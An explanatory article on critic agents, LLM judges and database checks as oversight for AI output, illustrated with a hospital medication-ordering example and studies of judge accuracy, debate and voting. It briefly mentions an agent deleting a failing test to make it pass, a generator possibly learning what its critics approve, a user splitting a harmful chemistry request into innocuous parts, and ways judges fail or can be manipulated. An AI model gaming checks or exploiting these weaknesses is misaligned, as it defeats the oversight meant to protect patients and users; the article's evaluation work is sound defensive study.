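# Critic agents and database checks as safety measures where rules are hard to write

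## Why some safety rules are hard to write down

Critic agents and database checks examine an AI system's output before anyone relies on it. A critic agent is a second language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a request) that reviews the output of the first. A database check looks up claims or components of the output, such as the names of drugs or chemicals, in records that people maintain separately from the AI system. Developers use these measures when they cannot write a requirement as a rule for an ordinary program to test. Medicine, software and scholarly publishing have long used such lookups, while review by language models is only a few years old.

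### Rules and standards

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a language model that can take several steps and operate other software on its own, to draft medication orders for doctors to sign. One requirement might be "never exceed 4 g a day of this drug". A program can test that by adding up the doses and comparing the total with 4 g. This is an explicit rule, meaning a condition precise enough for a program to decide whether an output meets it. Another requirement might be "the plan suits this patient". An experienced doctor can apply it, and two experienced doctors will often agree, but neither could write out the complete test for a programmer. Legal writers call this kind of requirement a standard.

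Even a long list of rules is an imperfect replacement for the standard, partly because so much depends on context. *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on AI agents that run scientific experiments, points out that the same action can have vastly different consequences in different settings. A dose that a healthy adult tolerates, for example, may injure someone whose liver is failing. The hospital can add a condition about the liver, but the amended rule works only if the record holds a recent and correct liver test. Much of what determines whether a plan is suitable never reaches the record in a form that a program can use, such as the fact that the patient lives alone and tends to forget the evening tablets.

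Even with perfect records, there would be too many exceptions to list. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient allow 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million. Most of them make no difference to the prescription, but the rule writer must know in advance which ones do. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI developer Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that rules often fail to anticipate every situation and lead to poor outcomes when people apply them rigidly where they no longer serve their goal. For example, a dying patient in severe pain may rightly receive a dose above the limit set for an ordinary ward.

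Safety rules are also hard to write because a program applies a rule's wording without access to its purpose. If the rule reads "no single order above 4 g a day", two 3 g orders of the same drug under different brand names both pass, and the patient receives 6 g. The hospital can close that gap once someone notices it, but the gaps nobody has noticed remain. Programmers meet the same problem when they ask an agent to make a failing test pass and the agent deletes the test.

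### How much meaning a translation loses

Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) measured the trouble with wording in one narrow setting. In *Planetarium*, they had language models translate English descriptions of simple puzzles into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation for planning programs. The puzzles involve stacking blocks, moving objects with a robot gripper and painting floor tiles. A PDDL problem file lists the puzzle's objects, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that must hold at the end. A conventional planner then computes a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the required ones.

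These translations are hard to score because many different files can describe the same puzzle. Zuo and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, adding any facts about the goal that the file leaves implicit. A translation counts as correct only if the algorithm can match its objects one-to-one with those in a reference translation so that the two graphs are the same. If the description doesn't specify which objects to use, as in "make a tower of height 3", the translation can use any suitable blocks.

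When GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, translated English descriptions of puzzles into PDDL, 96.1% of its files were grammatically valid, a planner could solve 94.4%, and only 24.8% described the right puzzle. About 70 in every 100 translations were therefore well-formed and solvable but described the wrong puzzle, and anyone who checked only that the planner had returned a plan would have accepted them all. The models had the most difficulty with abstract descriptions and with puzzles that contained many facts.

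These figures matter for safety because one popular proposal is to have a model translate plain-language requirements into formal notation and then use a conventional verifier to check plans against them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, discusses the Planetarium result and adds that the best model with extra training on the task reached 34.2%. It concludes that the translation step limits everything after it. If a requirement is mistranslated, the verifier can find no violation in an unsafe plan and so give false assurance. The same problem occurs in temporal logic, a notation for requirements about the order of events, such as "authentication must come before data access". Leading models produce well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time, but the review found no study with a rate of errors in meaning below 10% in open-ended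 domains.

The range of 24.8% to 34.2% is good evidence that a well-formed rule may have the wrong meaning, but a poor estimate of how often a translated safety rule would fail today. Dantas and colleagues give it the lowest of their four certainty grades because it comes from a single benchmark in a narrow domain. GPT-4o is also an old model, and current ones may well do better. On the other hand, the puzzles were a favourable case, because each has a definite meaning that a reference file records and an algorithm can compare. Nobody has a reference translation of "the plan suits this patient", so a hospital could not compute the equivalent figure.

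### The case for making constraints explicit

Some researchers think developers give up on explicit rules too early. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems in which several agents pass work to one another. A user may state a constraint once, in ordinary language, and its meaning can change when one agent summarises the conversation for the next. For example, "do not delete outside auth" (a folder of login code) can become "clean up irrelevant files". Li and colleagues propose storing each safety-critical constraint outside the agents' conversation, in a record with a test that a program can run and the constraint's scope, priority and expiry date. The system would run the tests before any critical action takes effect.

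This scheme can express many safety rules as permissions, labels or budgets, which can be enforced without a critic agent. In their example of a coding assistant, a permission lets the agent write to one folder only, and a label marks source code as proprietary so that the system can block any message that would send it to an outside service. Budgets can cap how much of something an agent may use or disclose. The hospital could likewise let its agent draft orders but not sign them, set a daily budget in grams for each drug, and use a recorded allergy to label a whole class of drugs.

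Li and colleagues tested a reduced version on 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark of multi-agent tasks that involve private information in healthcare, finance, law and business. With no defence, private data leaked in 68.9% of the runs, through the final answer, messages between agents or shared memory. Filtering only the final answer left the total at 68.8%, while explicit checks on all three channels reduced it to 5.7%. The test replayed old recordings, so the agents could not react to the checks. The disclosure policy also specified in advance which content was private. The experiment therefore shows that a program can enforce a constraint well once somebody has written it, but it did not test how many constraints people can write.

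Li and colleagues accept that "be careful with this data" differs in kind from an access rule, and that some constraints may have to be left to policy text, human review or escalation. They ask for an operational form only where a constraint decides whether a critical action may go ahead. They also acknowledge that their labels can be incomplete and that a program's description of an action can miss its side effects. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many constraints can be made operational. It seems sensible to convert those that can be, since a program applies an explicit rule consistently and with little effort, and to look for another way to handle the rest.

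### Judgement and rules in Claude's constitution

Anthropic faced a similar choice in guiding its own models. According to Fortune (2026), it previously trained Claude on a short list of principles, including one to prefer the least racist or sexist answer. The constitution of January 2026, which is central to Claude's training, mostly gives reasons instead. A company spokesperson told Fortune that models need to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules".

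According to Askell and colleagues, clear rules are transparent and predictable, make violations easier to identify, do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. Judgement is somewhat weaker in these respects, but it can adapt to new situations and weigh competing considerations. They prefer judgement for nearly everything, and reserve firm rules for cases in which errors would be severe enough to make predictability critical, individual judgement may not be robust enough, or the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. A short list of "hard constraints", things that Claude should never do, covers such cases.

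Askell and colleagues also fear that a narrow rule may teach a model something beyond the rule's own subject. If developers train Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even in unusual cases where this does not serve the person, the model could generalise to being the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person's needs. They offer this as their present understanding, give no measurements for the example, and acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. The constitution therefore shows how one leading developer weighs rules against judgement, but not whether that weighing is right. It also acknowledges that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate than rule-following, a drawback that applies equally to a critic that exercises judgement in place of a program that applies a rule.

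### What each substitute replaces

A critic applies the standard in place of a person. Tang and colleagues describe "critic models" as additional AI layers that assess and refine the main system's output and pick out errors, biases or harmful recommendations. The developer may give the critic a rubric (a list of criteria in ordinary language) or little more than an instruction to look for harm. In both cases the critic has to decide what the wording leaves open, much as a senior colleague would, and may decide wrongly. Critics that return only a score, a label or a preference, with no advice on revision, are known as judges.

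A database check replaces the labour of writing thousands of explicit rules one at a time. Each record in the reference database is an explicit fact, for example that drug A raises the blood level of drug B, and a single program applies all the records in the same way. The check itself requires no judgement, because the people who compiled the records already exercised it. It therefore helps only where the danger shows in something the program can look up. Tang and colleagues mention a chemistry example in which a user gets around this kind of safeguard by asking an agent for several innocuous components, one at a time, and combining them into something harmful. Looking up each component by itself would find nothing wrong.

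In the hospital example, the agent is the generator, meaning the model or agent whose output is being checked. An 81-year-old woman arrives with pneumonia, and the generator drafts orders for five drugs: an antibiotic, a painkiller at 4 g a day, the blood thinner she already takes, a blood pressure tablet and a sleeping tablet. The painkiller order passes the explicit rule because the dose equals the ceiling and does not exceed it. The database check compares all ten pairs of drugs and finds a recorded interaction between the antibiotic and the blood thinner. The critic, a separate model call or agent that reviews the generator's output, receives the admission notes together with the orders. The notes mention two falls in the past month, and a sleeping tablet makes another fall more likely, so the critic flags it for the generator to reconsider. A database of drug pairs could not have identified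 this problem, because the falls appear only in this patient's notes.

A check returns one of four verdicts: accept, revise, reject, or escalate the decision to a person. A verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false acceptance occurs when a check passes an output that is wrong or unsafe, for example if the critic overlooks the falls and accepts the orders. A false rejection occurs when a check flags an output that is correct and safe. The warning about the two drugs would be a false rejection if the doctors had already made the combination safe by lowering the dose of the blood thinner and arranging daily blood tests.

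The false acceptance rate is a share of the unsafe orders, while the false rejection rate is a share of the safe ones. When few orders are unsafe, even a low false rejection rate can mean that most warnings are false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sets of orders are unsafe. A check that passes 10 of the 50 has a false acceptance rate of 20%. If it also flags 95 of the 950 safe sets, its false rejection rate is 10%. Doctors then see 135 flags, of which 95, or about 70%, are false.

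Neither rate means much without the other, since a check that rejects everything never makes a false acceptance. Li and colleagues compared several redaction policies on held-out AgentLeak runs. The strictest policy let no forbidden information through, but it also removed every field that the final answers were allowed to contain. A more selective policy kept all of the permitted fields but had a forbidden exposure of 1.7%.

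## How one agent reviews another's work

A critic can judge only what the developer gives it. It needs the output and usually the original request, because nobody can tell whether an order for five drugs is right without knowing who the patient is. The developer may also include a rubric and some of the evidence the generator used. The hospital's critic, for example, needed the admission notes to flag the sleeping tablet.

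### The working loop

The critic reads these inputs, explains any possible faults it finds and returns a verdict. If the verdict is "revise", the generator receives the explanation and writes a new version. Without an explanation such as "the sleeping tablet is risky after two falls", the generator would have to guess which of the five drug orders to change. The critic then reviews the whole new version, since a replacement for the sleeping tablet could interact with the blood thinner.

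The generator and critic may never agree, so the developer sets a limit on the number of rounds and decides what the system does when it reaches that limit. It could accept the latest version, discard it or escalate it to a person. Accepting it is hard to defend where safety is at stake, because an output that the critic rejected every time would reach the patient as if it had been approved. Discarding it suits tasks such as brainstorming, where losing an output does little harm. A patient with pneumonia needs some set of orders, so in that case the system should hand the decision to a doctor.

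### A critic in a machine shop

*Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete loop of this kind in MAKA, a system that helps engineers machine titanium rotor blades. The cutting tool follows a programmed path, but the thin blade bends during cutting and the tool wears, so the finished surface can differ from the design by around a hundredth of an inch. An engineer asks for a correction in ordinary language. One agent interprets the request and passes it to an analysis agent, which must do its calculations with conventional software, or to a knowledge agent, which looks up constraints in a database of 2,701 facts about machining titanium. A critic agent reviews the result before the engineer sees it.

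The critic receives the request, the proposed answer and the system's working state, which includes loaded files, earlier results and a history of which agents have run. It makes four kinds of check. The answer must address the request. Every number must trace to an identified output of the analysis software. Every constraint that the knowledge agent retrieved must cite its database records. The proposed action must be physically plausible and stay within set bounds, such as a maximum adjustment to the tool's position.

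Suppose the blade needs a correction of 0.003 inches. The tool is tilted 25°, so the software splits the correction into a length adjustment of 0.003 × cos 25°, or 0.0027 inches, and a radius adjustment of 0.003 × sin 25°, or 0.0013 inches. A recommendation with a length adjustment of 0.0072 inches might look just as plausible, but the critic should send it back because that number appears nowhere in the software's output. Tracing a number to its source doesn't show that it is correct, however. If the analysis agent had loaded measurements of the wrong blade, both adjustments would still match the software's output. The citations have a similar weakness, because a language model extracted the 2,701 facts from four technical papers and may have misread some of them.

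An ordinary program could make some of these checks, such as matching numbers with software outputs or comparing an adjustment with its maximum, but deciding whether an answer addresses the request takes judgement.

MAKA's critic returns one of three verdicts: accept, revise or escalate. With "revise", it chooses which agent should act next and writes that agent's instructions. With "escalate", it gives the engineer the proposed answer, the checks that failed and the minimum additional information it needs from a person. A fixed budget limits the number of reviews for each request, and an answer that still fails when the budget runs out goes to the engineer. Even an accepted recommendation needs the engineer's approval before anyone uses it on a machine. The engineer can also overrule the critic, and the system records that decision.

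To test the critic, Hoang and colleagues gave MAKA 75 questions with each of six open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained files). They deleted about 30% of the hints about which software tools each question required, then ran every question with and without the critic. They scored tool selection with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when the system omits required tools or calls unnecessary ones. The average was 0.29 without the critic and 0.67 with it. In 61% of the runs with deleted hints, MAKA missed at least one required tool without the critic but called all of them with it.

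This is good evidence that the loop repairs incomplete work but little evidence about safety, since the experiment did not measure how often the critic accepted a dangerous adjustment. The runs without a critic also had no second attempt, so some of the improvement may have come from trying again. A fairer comparison would have given both versions the same number of attempts.

### Overall judgement or a rubric

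The simplest way to instruct a critic is to ask it whether the output is safe. The critic may then notice a danger that nobody thought to list, but people can't tell from its verdict which dangers it considered. A more detailed instruction gives the critic a rubric. For drug orders in a hospital, the rubric might have separate criteria for whether each dose suits the patient's age and kidneys, whether the notes give a reason for each drug, and whether the plan takes account of recent events such as falls. People can then see which criterion an order failed. But the critic may neglect whatever the rubric omits, which is a milder form of the problem with explicit rules.

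*Hypothesis Generation for Materials Discovery and Design* (Kumbhar, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes AccelMat, a system in which GPT-4o writes 20 suggestions for a new material. Critics then answer yes or no on whether each suggestion meets the goal and every constraint, and give their reasons. In one published run, the goal was a self-healing coating to protect metal structures at sea, and two of the three approved suggestions were identical, word for word. The critics' instructions asked about the goal and the constraints but didn't mention duplicates.

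The same run shows why a critic should give reasons. Two critics rejected another of the coatings and one approved it. The published explanation for the approval describes a coating made of different materials from the one suggested, a mismatch that a bare "yes" would have hidden.

Developers also have to decide how to combine a rubric's criteria. To compare versions of AccelMat, Kumbhar and colleagues had another model rate the suggestions on six criteria, including scientific plausibility, novelty and feasibility, and averaged the scores. Averaging is reasonable for comparing systems but would be a poor rule for accepting a single output, because on a scale of one to five, a suggestion with top marks on five criteria and the lowest mark for plausibility still averages 4.3. MAKA's critic may also compute an overall quality score, but it can accept an answer only if every explicit check passes.

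### One critic or several

AccelMat gives three critics, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the same instructions and keeps a suggestion only if all three approve it. Requiring unanimity reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Suppose each critic passes 20% of unsafe outputs and flags 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. All three would pass only 0.8% of the unsafe outputs (0.2³), but at least one would flag 27% of the safe ones (1 − 0.9³). Unanimity would offer much less protection if the critics tended to miss the same faults.

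When the generator received a summary of the critics' comments and could revise up to five times, the average number of suggestions that all the critics approved rose from 11 to 18 out of 20. That may mean the suggestions improved, or that the generator learned what these critics approve. Four doctoral students in materials science rated 42 suggestions and found those written with feedback more refined but still conventional. Kumbhar and colleagues acknowledge that the critics may be scientifically wrong even when they all agree.

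Another arrangement gives each critic a set role. *34 Examples of LLM Applications in Materials Science and Chemistry* (2025) describes a system for research on cement and concrete in which specialised agents propose hypotheses and evaluate their feasibility, utility and novelty. In the hospital, one critic could look only for doses that are wrong for the patient's age, another for drugs that make recent problems worse, and a third for gaps in the treatment of the pneumonia. Separate roles are meant to ensure that every criterion gets attention, since a single critic might report the first serious fault and overlook a second. They also make disagreement easier to interpret, because if only the dose critic objects, the doctor knows to check the doses.

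### What the critic sees of the generator's work

AccelMat's critics see the goal, the constraints and the latest suggestions. MAKA's critic also sees the working state, which it needs to trace numbers to their sources. Hiding the generator's conversation keeps the critic from reading a persuasive account of why the sleeping tablet is harmless, which might lead it to repeat the generator's mistake. Experiments are needed to determine whether hiding the conversation, or using a different model as critic, reduces shared mistakes.

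Developers can give a critic the evidence without the generator's argument. The hospital's critic needs the admission notes and blood results, but not the generator's reasons for choosing each drug. However, hiding the conversation does not always hide the argument. AccelMat's generator includes a justification in each suggestion, so its critics read that too.

### Critics among other kinds of verification

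Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scientific Intelligence*, survey AI agents for scientific research and sort their verification methods into four kinds, according to the source of the verdict:

- In self-correction, a model criticises and revises its own output.
- Multi-agent critique gives the review to other agents, often with set roles.
- Human oversight leaves important decisions to an expert.
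- Tool-based validation uses software, simulators or databases.

They illustrate all four methods with a plan for a battery cathode that must store more than 200 milliampere-hours per gram and last at least 500 charging cycles. In self-correction, the model finds that its material lasts only 480 cycles and proposes adding magnesium and a protective coating. In multi-agent critique, agents acting as a materials designer and an engineer accept the capacity but withhold approval because of other properties. A human chemist approves a version with less cobalt. The tools calculate the material's chemical stability and simulate how fast its capacity fades.

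Critic agents fall mainly under multi-agent critique, and database checks mainly under tool-based validation. In same-model review, a fresh call to the generator's own model checks the work. This lies between self-correction and multi-agent critique because the reviewer has the same training as the generator but need not see its conversation. Ren and colleagues note that developers can combine the four kinds so that each catches different errors. MAKA does this with a critic, conventional software and an engineer's approval.

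### Debate and majority voting

In multi-agent debate, each agent acts as both generator and critic. Several agents first answer a question independently. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning, and keeps or changes its own answer. After a set number of rounds, the system takes the most common answer. Because debate includes this majority vote, comparing it with a single agent cannot separate the benefit of discussion from the benefit of collecting several answers. A fair test compares debate with voting alone, using the same number of model calls for each.

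*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) ran this test with 23 fairly small open-weight models from eleven families of developers. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers. The comparison used the most common of nine independent answers from the same model. Each task had 100 problems, and the table gives the percentage correct, averaged over the models.

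| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School mathematics in words | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic multiple choice | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Commonsense multiple choice | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate beat a single agent on every task except arithmetic, where there was little room for improvement. It tied with a vote over nine answers on three tasks and lost to it on commonsense questions. Debate also processed 3.4 times as much text as the vote, because the agents reread one another's answers in every round. When 80 teams of three different models debated, they scored 88.4%, while a vote over nine answers from the same models scored 89.4%.

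These results depended on correcting for blank answers. Debate transcripts grow with each round. For five models that reason at length, the transcripts filled the space available for a reply, so the agents returned blank answers. In one set of comparisons, debate appeared to trail voting by 1.8 percentage points. After Ferreira and colleagues repeated the affected runs with more space, the gap was 0.06 points. Earlier experiments that did not check for blank answers may have made debate look worse than it is.

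*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) explains mathematically why discussion adds so little. In its model, an agent holds a weight for each possible answer, and the chance that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer. Suppose an agent has weight 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from agents with the same chance of being right. On average, three are right and two are wrong, so the weights become 9 and 6, and the agent's chance of being right is still 9/15, or 60%. A particular debate may raise or lower that chance, but the average change is zero, which makes the process a martingale.

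Taking a majority vote can improve accuracy. If five independent answers each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 68% of the time, and with nine answers this rises to about 73%. But voting strengthens whichever answer the model tends to give. If each answer has only a 40% chance of being right, and the wrong answers all make the same mistake, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time.

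The model's main simplification is that agents count answers and ignore arguments. Ferreira and colleagues found that arguments, or something else in the exchange, help a little. Agents changed from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%, whereas in a pure martingale these rates would balance. Nearly all the benefit came in the first exchange. Still, with the same number of calls, voting over independent answers did at least as well as having agents exchange arguments.

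Choi and colleagues also compared debate and voting among five agents on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting averaged 76.9% and the best form of debate 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. Voting also took fewer calls, because it used only the five initial answers and debate added ten more. Voting's lead with Qwen came entirely from arithmetic, where it scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six sets, the two were almost level.

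Two other comparisons favour debate by small margins. *MADIAVE* (2025) tested GPT-4o on inferring product attributes that are not stated outright, with ten calls for each method. Debate between two agents over five rounds scored 87.9%, a majority vote 86.7% and a single answer 85.7%. But debate among five agents over two rounds scored 86.2%, slightly below the vote. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), a study of open-weight models, found debate slightly ahead on average, with many wins offset by losses.

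Assigning personalities to the agents does not reliably help either. Ferreira and colleagues gave agents unusual styles of thinking, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and accuracy generally fell. The largest drop, 7.3 points on commonsense questions, came when the three personas were nearly the same. Choi and colleagues got better results with personas that suited the task. On medical questions, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist raised the vote's accuracy from 79.4% to 82.4% and the best debate result from 81.6% to 84.2%. Neither experiment tested assigning a critic a particular fault to look for, which is different from giving it a personality.

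For questions with short, definite answers, the evidence favours having agents answer independently and vote by default, because debate takes more computation and any advantage is small. The models in these experiments are small or, like GPT-4o, well behind the current leaders, so stronger models might make better use of debate. A hospital could use the same method for verdicts by asking nine critics separately whether to accept the orders and counting their replies. It would still need at least one explanation, since the generator can't learn what to change from a vote count.

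Debate may be more useful when the agents know different things. Ferreira and colleagues note that earlier research found its clearest benefits in such cases, while the agents in their own experiments all read the same question. Choi and colleagues showed how much outside information could add by locking an agent's answer once it was correct. After five rounds, this raised the Qwen average from about 71% to 83%, compared with 77% for voting. A working system couldn't do this because it wouldn't know the right answers in advance. Access to the patient's notes or a drug database is a partial substitute, since it lets a critic supply facts the other agents lack.

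## How often a critic's verdict is right

To test a critic, researchers run it on outputs that people have labeled and compare its verdicts with the labels. Suppose doctors review 1,000 sets of drug orders and find 20 unsafe. The critic flags 80% of the unsafe sets and 5% of the safe ones.

| | Critic flags | Critic accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors say unsafe | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Doctors say safe | 49 | 931 | 980 |
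| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The critic's verdict matches the doctors' on 947 sets (16 + 931), or 94.7%. A useless critic that accepted everything would match on 980 sets, or 98%. Nearly all the orders are safe, so any critic that usually accepts orders will usually match the doctors.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

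κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the critic flagged the same number of sets at random. The doctors call 2% of the sets unsafe and the critic flags 6.5%. By chance, both would say "unsafe" for 0.02 × 0.065 = 0.0013 of the sets and "safe" for 0.98 × 0.935 = 0.9163, so pₑ is 0.9176. Kappa is then (0.947 − 0.9176) / (1 − 0.9176), or about 0.36. It would be 1 for perfect agreement, and it is 0 for the critic that accepts everything, because that critic's observed and chance agreement are both 98%.

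Kappa weights a missed danger and a false alarm equally, so a hospital would also want to know how often each verdict is right. Only 16 of the 65 flagged sets, about one in four, are unsafe. The 935 accepted sets still include 4 unsafe ones, so review has cut the unsafe share from 2% to about 0.4%.

These figures depend on the generator as well as the critic. If 200 of the 1,000 sets were unsafe, the same critic would flag 160 unsafe sets and 40 safe ones. Four in five flags would be right, and kappa would rise to 0.75, even though the critic's two error rates had not changed. Testing a critic on many unsafe outputs can therefore give a hospital too much confidence in the critic's warnings.

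The human labels can also be wrong, so some disagreements between the critic and the labeller will be the labeller's mistake. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments with language models as judges in healthcare. In one, clinicians checked statements in summaries of hospital stays against the patients' records. They agreed with one another on 88.5% of the simple claims taken from machine-written summaries, but on only 66.6% of the sentences that clinicians had written. In another, a judge based on GPT-4o caught errors that a human reviewer had missed, such as drugs that did not belong in an answer about asthma.

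### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The largest comparison of judges so far is Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 general-purpose models from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgements in March and April 2026. Each judge read two answers to a request and chose the better one. The answers came from three benchmarks:

- MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons in which human experts preferred one answer or declared a tie.
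- JudgeBench has 350 items, including mathematics and coding problems, with labels for objective correctness.
- RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

The table gives results for six of the judges. Repeatability has a maximum of 1, which means the judge always gives the same verdict when asked again. Position bias, explained in the next part, is 0 when the order of the answers does not affect the judge overall.

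| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.932 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.988 | 0.125 |
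| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.992 | 0.192 |

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33 to 41 points below its raw agreement, counting a kappa of 0.50 as 50 points. Chance agreement, to which Norman and colleagues attribute the gap, can explain only part of it. If the three labels were equally likely, chance agreement would be one third, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 84.9% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.77, but the reported kappa is 0.511. The rest of the gap probably arises because the raw figure excludes comparisons that experts called ties, while kappa includes them, and the judges rarely matched the experts on ties. Whatever the cause, "85% agreement" overstates how well the judge reproduced the experts' labels.

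A judge's rank on one benchmark was also a poor guide to its rank on another. Norman and colleagues report a largest shift of 14 places, but in their full results Llama 3.3 70B moved 15, from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench. Part of the reason is that kappas on MT-Bench range only from 0.376 to 0.511, compared with 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench, so a small difference can move a judge several places on MT-Bench. MT-Bench also tests whether a judge picks the answer people prefer, while JudgeBench tests whether it picks the correct one, so JudgeBench is probably the better guide for a critic that checks drug orders.

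Newer judges did much better on JudgeBench. GPT-4o, one of AccelMat's three critics, had a kappa of 0.309, compared with 0.606 for GPT-5.4 and 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. Results from GPT-4o may therefore be a poor guide to what a current critic can do. The experiment may also understate the newer models' accuracy, because Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted the step-by-step reasoning that several of them normally do before answering. The experiment used only English text and a single set of instructions, so it doesn't show how the judges would do with a medical rubric.

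### Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Norman and colleagues measured it by showing each pair of answers in both orders. A judge that ignored the order would choose the first answer half the time, and the bias is the distance from one half. Qwen 3 8B had a bias of 19 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 12.5, yet these two had the highest repeatability of all the judges. Norman and colleagues list both among the judges that companies widely use in production.

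High repeatability does not rule out bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would also give the same verdict every time. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench comparisons and 37% of JudgeBench comparisons. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 4% and 2%. A developer who uses a critic to choose between two versions of a treatment plan can show it both orders and disregard any preference that changes. A critic that reviews one plan at a time avoids order bias, although it may still lean towards accepting or rejecting plans.

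Another way to test a judge is to change an output and see whether the verdict changes when it should. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven judges assess whether scientific claims went further than their evidence allowed. Some edits changed only the wording, for example by reordering clauses. Others changed the meaning by applying the claim to more situations or making it more certain, and human annotators confirmed that these edits changed the correct verdict. In the hospital, an edit that adds certainty might change "this drug may reduce falls" to "this drug reduces falls".

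The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning. They were more likely to detect an edit that made a claim broader than one that made it more certain. A critic that behaved this way would seem dependable in a repeatability test and still miss a small change of wording that made a recommendation unsafe. However, Chen and colleagues tested claims about evidence, and a judge may respond differently to a change of dose.

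They also found that agreement with human labels can come from superficial features. A simple predictor that used only surface features of the answers, such as length, matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, where random guessing would match about half. In RewardBench, the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between answer length and their judges' verdicts on MT-Bench, so these judges were probably not relying on length alone. But where surface features predict the labels this well, agreement is weaker evidence that a judge has understood the content.

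### Judging whether an output is harmful

Some developers train models specifically to recognise harmful outputs. These safety judges tend to agree closely with people on standard test sets. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines whether they stay accurate when the data or the model that wrote the outputs changes. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and gathered answers from four open-weight models during adversarial testing. An automatic judge selected the answers it classed as harmful, and hired labellers rated 6,642 of these from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. In a check of 90 labelling assignments, the researchers agreed with the labellers' harmful-or-harmless decisions 95% of the time.

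The paper compared the verdicts of four other safety judges with human labels on 2,746 answers, half of them harmful. The judges were right 53% or 57% of the time on average (the paper gives both figures), little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy depended on which model wrote the answer. With requests in their original wording, one judge correctly judged 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Accuracy also varied by subject, and the average reached 70% on the 41 requests the judges found easiest.

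These figures come from hard cases, so they do not mean that safety judges are right only half the time in ordinary use. People labelled only answers that an automatic judge had already flagged, so the set leaves out most of the plain refusals that any judge should recognise. For the same reason, it does not show how many harmful answers the first judge missed. The four judges are also fairly old, and stronger models might do better. Still, the results give developers a reason to test a critic on outputs from the generator it will review, instead of relying on its accuracy elsewhere. People can also manipulate judges into giving wrong verdicts, so accuracy on ordinary outputs may overstate the protection against someone trying to get past the check.

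A narrower question makes the critic's task easier. In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents that search the web repeat dangerous or misleading material. Each of their 300 test cases combines an ordinary question with one unreliable web page, which they place among genuine search results. A language model specifies in advance the bad outcome the page might cause and writes a checklist for recognising it. Another language model, the safety evaluator, receives the question, the outcome, the checklist and the agent's answer, and reasons through them to decide whether the outcome occurred.

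If the unreliable page recommends a dangerous dose of a cold remedy, the evaluator only has to decide whether the answer passes on that recommendation, not what "unsafe" means. Dong and colleagues report more than 95% agreement with people. That is raw agreement, so it may overstate the evaluator's accuracy if most of the answers had the same label. The evaluator's task is also easier because the test designers planted the danger and could specify what to look for. A hospital could write similar checklists for known dangers, such as sleeping tablets for patients who have fallen.

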